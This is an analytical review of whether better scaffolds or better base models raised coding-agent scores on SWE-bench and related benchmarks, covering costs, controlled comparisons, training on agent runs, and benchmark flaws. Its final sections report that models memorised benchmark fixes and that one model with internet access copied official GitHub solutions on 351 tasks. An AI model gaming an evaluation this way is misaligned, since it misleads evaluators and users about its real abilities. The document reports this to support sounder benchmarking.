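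In July 2024, the first version of Agentless resolved 82 issues (27.3%) at $0.34. It used the same GPT-4o model as the later version, along with existing tests and a majority vote, but no reproduction tests. The later version resolves 81 issues without reproduction tests, so adding them accounts for almost all of the gain of nearly five percentage points between versions. The cost doubled.

Choosing the best patch every time would have solved another 30 issues. For the remaining 174, none of the 40 candidates passed. The score levelled off at around 40 patches per issue because later candidates rarely changed the outcome of the vote.

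### Where agents had the advantage

Agentless did better than the other open-source systems in the comparison, but eight closed-source ones scored higher on Lite, up to 43.0%. To find where the gap came from, Xia and colleagues compared the systems on the 249 issues left after removing the flawed ones. Agentless was about as good as the leading closed-source systems when the issue gave some clue to where the fix belonged, such as a description, an error trace or a useful keyword, but the closed-source agents did better when there was no clue.

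Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' more complex searches. Agentless chooses its three files at the start and has no step for going back. In 18% of all Lite issues, that choice missed a file that the developers had changed. However, most developers of the closed-source systems did not disclose their base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using an agent or a pipeline from the effect of the model.

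By contrast, Agentless did well on issues that included runnable code to reproduce the bug, probably because it turned the examples into tests. Most of the other systems did worse on these issues than on average, but MentatBot, a closed-source system that also had a separate step for writing tests, did well. A fixed procedure can thus ensure that the model always carries out a useful step, but it cannot adapt when an early step goes wrong.

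### Why published costs differ

Papers report two different costs per issue for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite. Yang and colleagues give $1.67, averaged over only the issues that SWE-agent resolved, while the AutoCodeRover and Agentless papers give $2.51, averaged over all the issues it attempted. Unsuccessful runs lasted longer, and the two figures together imply that an unresolved issue cost about $2.70, which is plausible given SWE-agent's $4 limit.

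| System and base model | Average per issue attempted | Average per issue resolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | $2.51 | $1.67 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | $2.53 | not reported |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4 Turbo | $0.43 | not reported |
| SpecRover, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.65 | $0.36 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o | $0.70 | not reported |

Ruan and colleagues mixed the two methods when they compared SpecRover's $0.65 with SWE-agent's $1.67, so SpecRover's advantage looked smaller than it was.

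Prices also differ between models. SWE-agent used about twice as many tokens with GPT-4o as with GPT-4 Turbo, for almost the same cost. Comparisons within one model family are more informative. With GPT-4 Turbo, AutoCodeRover processed about 37,000 tokens per issue and SWE-agent 245,000. With GPT-4o, Agentless processed 78,000 and SWE-agent 498,000. In both cases the more constrained system processed less than a sixth as many tokens, largely because an agent's growing history goes back into the prompt at every turn.

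### What became of the two projects

OpenAI used Agentless to report results on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o in August 2024 and for its o1 models in September. In December the Agentless team reported 40.7% on SWE-bench Lite and 50.8% on Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below what OpenHands had announced a month earlier. The December announcement was still the newest item on the project's page in May 2026, according to a copy held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so active development had probably stopped.

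Two of the Agentless researchers, Chunqiu Steven Xia and Lingming Zhang, later worked on a system with the opposite design. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that starts with only a shell and extends its own scaffold while it works on an issue.

By November 2024, version 2 of AutoCodeRover had reached 37.3% on Lite and 46.2% on Verified. Its developers had also formed a start-up, which Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, acquired in February 2025 (Sonar, 2025).

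At Sonar, the team dropped the two fixed stages. Its new agent has a shell, a file editor and AutoCodeRover's structural search, and decides for itself what order to work in. Ruan reports that with the same base model, this change raised the score on Verified from about 58% to 70%. Shorter, less prescriptive instructions, combined with extended thinking, raised it to 75%. The new workflow also put more emphasis on testing patches, so autonomy may not explain all of the first gain. Still, the gain suggests that separating the stages, which had helped GPT-4, was limiting the models of late 2025.

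The agent reached 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, when Sonar (2026) described it as a research project that was not for sale. AutoCodeRover's commercial successor, the SonarQube Remediation Agent, followed in May. It has a narrower task than the 2024 system because it handles only problems that Sonar's own code analysis has detected (Sonar, 2026).

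## Did better scaffolds or better models raise the scores?

Better scaffolds and better models both raised the scores, but it is unclear from most published scores how much each contributed, because developers usually paired a new scaffold with a new base model. Separating their effects requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Researchers made a few such comparisons in 2024 and more careful ones in 2025 and 2026.

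### A worked example from 2024

In late 2024 Xia and colleagues listed the scores of several systems on SWE-bench Verified. In December Xia and colleagues added a result for Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completes a small grid:

| Scaffold | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 22.4% | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| AutoCodeRover v2 | not reported | 38.4% | not reported |
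| Agentless | not reported | 38.8% | 50.8% |

Moving from SWE-agent with GPT-4o to Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the score by 27.6 percentage points. There are two ways to divide up this gain:

- Changing the model first adds 10.4 points, and changing the scaffold then adds 17.2.
- Changing the scaffold first adds 15.6 points, and changing the model then adds 12.0.

The scaffold's share is 62% in the first case and 57% in the second. The shares differ because Claude's lead over GPT-4o was slightly larger in Agentless than in SWE-agent. Neither order is more correct. The shares also depend on the models chosen. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o in SWE-agent added only 0.8 points, so with those two models, almost the whole gain would have come from the scaffold.

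Model versions are a bigger problem, because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a stronger one in October. The SWE-agent score probably comes from the June version and the Agentless score from the October version, although neither is labelled. In Anthropic's scaffold, the October version scored 49% and the June version 33%. If the difference was just as large in Agentless, the June version would have scored about 35% there, barely more than in SWE-agent. That estimate is probably too low, since it would put the June version behind GPT-4o. Still, much of the 17.2-point gap between the two scores could be due to the newer model.

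On SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 issues and SWE-agent resolved 55. Agentless generated 40 candidate patches per issue, while SWE-agent ran only once. With four candidates, Agentless still resolved 80 issues, so the extra patches explain less than half of its lead. Agentless also cost less than SWE-agent, so higher spending doesn't explain the lead either.

Even a single score in the table is uncertain. The table gives 38.8% for GPT-4o in Agentless, but OpenAI measured 33.2% in August 2024. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default settings or the closest documented ones. It must also have used an earlier version of Agentless, probably the one that did not yet write tests to reproduce bugs.

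### The case for scaffolds

OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with an early retrieval scaffold and 28.3% with CodeR, a closed-source agent system. It concluded that developers should keep testing a model for safety after its training has ended, because better scaffolds can still make it more capable.

That range is wide partly because the system at its lower end had one attempt and could not run code. GPT-4 Turbo reached 11.0% with a plain shell and a demonstration, so about a third of the range came from just letting the model act in a loop. CodeR also cost $3.34 per issue, compared with $0.13 for retrieval.

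Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, concluded for the research organisation Epoch AI that scaffolds matter as much as models. They based this on three comparisons:

| Base model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's setup) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |

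These gains are large, but Brand and Denain did not compare them with the differences between models in one scaffold, so "as much as" is a judgement. The DeepSeek result may also reflect how well the model and scaffold work together more than the scaffold's quality. Epoch AI's setup used SWE-agent's tools, and some of the models it tested often failed to call them correctly. Agentless doesn't require the model to call tools, so it would suit a model with that weakness.

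*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) later argued for the importance of scaffolds. With Claude Sonnet 4, the scaffold it introduced resolved 74.6% of Verified, compared with 72.8% for OpenHands and 66.6% for SWE-agent. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved only 70.6% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold appeared to make up for an older model.

Results like these are hard to reproduce exactly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists 72.4% for SWE-agent and 70.4% for OpenHands with the same model, which reverses their order. Different settings could explain this. The Confucius developers found that scores were sensitive to how much they let Claude think.

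### The case for models

In October 2024 Anthropic tested its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately minimal scaffold with a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model chose its own steps and continued until it decided it was finished or ran out of context. The model resolved 49% of Verified, above the previous best score of 45%. Claude 3 Opus had scored 22% in the same scaffold.

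The scaffold was small, but Anthropic had designed its interface carefully. The editing tool replaced text only if it occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error. It also required full file paths, because models made mistakes with relative ones after changing folders. SWE-agent had introduced guardrails of this kind, and Anthropic built its code on the SWE-agent framework.

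The biggest change was in the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic, the new version corrected itself more often and tried different solutions when one failed, sometimes over more than 100 turns. Xia and colleagues had criticised agents partly for poor self-correction.

With this model, the scaffold seemed to matter less. Neubig and Wang reported 53% for OpenHands with the October version, and Agentless reached 50.8%, probably with the same version. A two-tool agent, a general-purpose platform and a fixed pipeline scored within 4 points of each other, which is about the sampling error on 500 issues. With GPT-4o, the gap between SWE-agent and Agentless had been almost 16 points.

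SWE-agent's developers took simplification further in July 2025 with mini-SWE-agent, the shell-only agent behind the "Bash Only" leaderboard. It has roughly 100 lines of code, and SWE-bench uses it so that differences in score reflect the models and not the software around them. The survey's figures for Verified allow a comparison between mini-SWE-agent and the scaffolds that model developers used for their own announcements:

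| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| GPT-5 family | 72.8% | 80.0% | 7.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences get smaller for the newer models, but the evidence for a trend is weak because developers chose their own test settings and the GPT-5 row may combine different models. The rise within mini-SWE-agent is much clearer. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, almost 30 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a better scaffold cannot explain that increase.

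The public leaderboards also fit this account. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined all 147 entries on Lite and Verified up to May 2025. Fixed pipelines, single agents and groups of agents all appeared close to the top, while most of the best entries used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. This was not a controlled experiment, and teams with good scaffolds would also tend to pick the best available model.

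### Training models to work in scaffolds

One reason why newer models need less help is that developers now train them to act as agents. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works for an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team:

1. The team built about 800,000 coding tasks by inserting bugs into existing projects, partly using earlier open datasets such as SWE-smith. It kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again.
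2. A larger Qwen model worked on synthetic tasks in several scaffolds, including SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code.
3. The team discarded failed runs and those with malformed tool calls, and trained the new model on the rest.

More training on a scaffold's runs steadily improved performance in that scaffold, but the gains carried over poorly to others. Training on OpenHands runs helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately in OpenHands.

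It is hard to divide credit between scaffolds and models because the scaffolds of 2024 helped produce training data for later models, so part of their contribution now appears as an improvement in the model. A model may also do badly in an unfamiliar scaffold, even if that scaffold is at least as good as the one it was trained in. Comparing models in mini-SWE-agent is therefore not perfectly neutral, because some have been trained on its runs and others may not have been.

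### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

Several studies in 2026 ran the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of work done through a command line. *ContextBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 500 difficult issues in several programming languages. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) used 65 tasks in which an agent has to make software run faster. All three found fairly small differences in success between scaffolds:

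| Study | Scaffolds | Largest gap between scaffolds | Largest gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 8 points | 10 points |
| *ContextBench* | mini-SWE-agent, Agentless, SWE-agent, OpenHands, Prometheus | 6 points | one model only |
| *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* | OpenHands, OpenCode, Claude Code | 3.3 points | 12.7 points |

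Vats and Golev used only 50 tasks, so even their largest gap could have been due to chance. In the performance study, the gap between models was statistically significant, but the one between scaffolds was not.

*ContextBench* also measured how well each scaffold found the code that human experts considered necessary for a fix. On a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary files, mini-SWE-agent scored highest, at 0.63, and Agentless lowest, at 0.39. Yet their resolve rates were only 2 points apart, at 47.2% and 45.2%. Agents often looked at the right code but failed to use it in the patch, so better searching alone would have helped them little. Agentless had been far ahead of SWE-agent with GPT-4o, but was almost 4 points behind it with GPT-5. This may be partly because Agentless was designed for Python.

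In November 2026, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reported an even less favourable result for elaborate scaffolds. It tested four models in each of four scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, OpenAI's Codex, OpenHands and one called pi. The test had 58 chains of successive requests, each chain on one evolving codebase. None of the other three scaffolds improved on mini-SWE-agent for any model, and in five of the twelve comparisons the other scaffold was clearly worse.

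Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?*, a 2026 analysis of public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL runs 18 models on a range of tasks, typically with one general-purpose scaffold and one specialised scaffold per benchmark. Once the researchers accounted for the benchmark and the price of each run, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than models did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

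The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a single general scaffold that requires the model to write Python code for every action, and caution that their results depend on this choice. The other studies mostly compared established coding agents, which already have a loop, a shell and a way to edit files. Scaffolds look important when the baseline is weak, as retrieval was in OpenAI's range of GPT-4 scores.

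The tasks also differ. HAL includes web browsing and scientific research, where a scaffold may supply tools that a shell does not. Even within coding, scaffolds with the same average score can perform differently on particular kinds of task. Vats and Golev found OpenHands and OpenCode equal overall, but OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts at writing new programs and OpenCode in only 6. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the earlier test by Yin and colleagues.

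The outcome measure probably matters most. Three of the other four studies give success rates without regard to price, while Gundlach and colleagues looked at accuracy for a given price, which a wasteful scaffold can ruin without solving fewer tasks. Accounting for price may also hide some of the models' contribution, because stronger models tend to cost more. In addition, the researchers converted each accuracy p to a different scale:

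logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the same percentage-point difference between scaffolds counts more when scores are near 100% than when they are near 50%. For example, an improvement from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

Vats and Golev's results on cost point in the same direction as those of Gundlach and colleagues. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this figure needs caution because the scaffolds count tokens differently. Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn with the Qwen model, which is implausibly low for an agent that sends its growing history back to the model each turn. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals both include repeated text, differed by less than a factor of two.

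Averages also hide differences between models. On GAIA, a HAL benchmark of questions for general assistants, switching scaffolds raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order after the switch, compared with 50% for random ordering.

### Flawed and memorised issues

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit that made it less certain whether scaffolds or models had raised scores on the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the issues, even though human developers had already screened the whole benchmark in 2024.

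Most of the flaws were in the tests. In one issue from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue text never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In other cases, the tests cover several bugs while the issue describes only one.

The flawed issues make up about 16% of Verified. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% eight months earlier. A system that solved all the other issues would score about 84%, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 82.6%.

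Models can exceed such a limit if they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django issue whose tests require a setting, edit_only, that the issue doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of Django had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some issues or their fixes, in some cases word for word.

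Contamination affects the two kinds of comparison differently. When researchers test one model in two scaffolds, the model has memorized the same fixes in both, so a gap between the scaffolds is still informative. The gap may understate the difference between them, because a model that has memorized a fix needs less help finding the code. When researchers test two models in one scaffold, the newer model may score higher simply because its training data included more of the answers. The best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the 31 suspicious issues alone are worth 6.2 points, enough to account for that rise. The increase of almost 30 points in mini-SWE-agent is too large to explain this way, but it probably overstates how much the models improved.

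### From Verified to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. The public part of SWE-bench Pro had 731 tasks, which were longer than Verified's and covered several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by OpenAI that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In their revision, published in October, Dan, Da and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

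They also found that agents could look up the answers. With internet access, one leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114, or almost 16% of the benchmark. The revised benchmark lets agents contact only the model during a run and grades each patch in a fresh container.

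Leading systems solve nearly all of the revised benchmark too. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 99.4% of its 642 tasks. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent resolved 97.5%, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 96.9%. Most models appear in only one scaffold, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, and scores this high leave little room for either effect to show. Scores on a harder subset range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it has only 51 tasks, so each task changes a score by about 2 percentage points.
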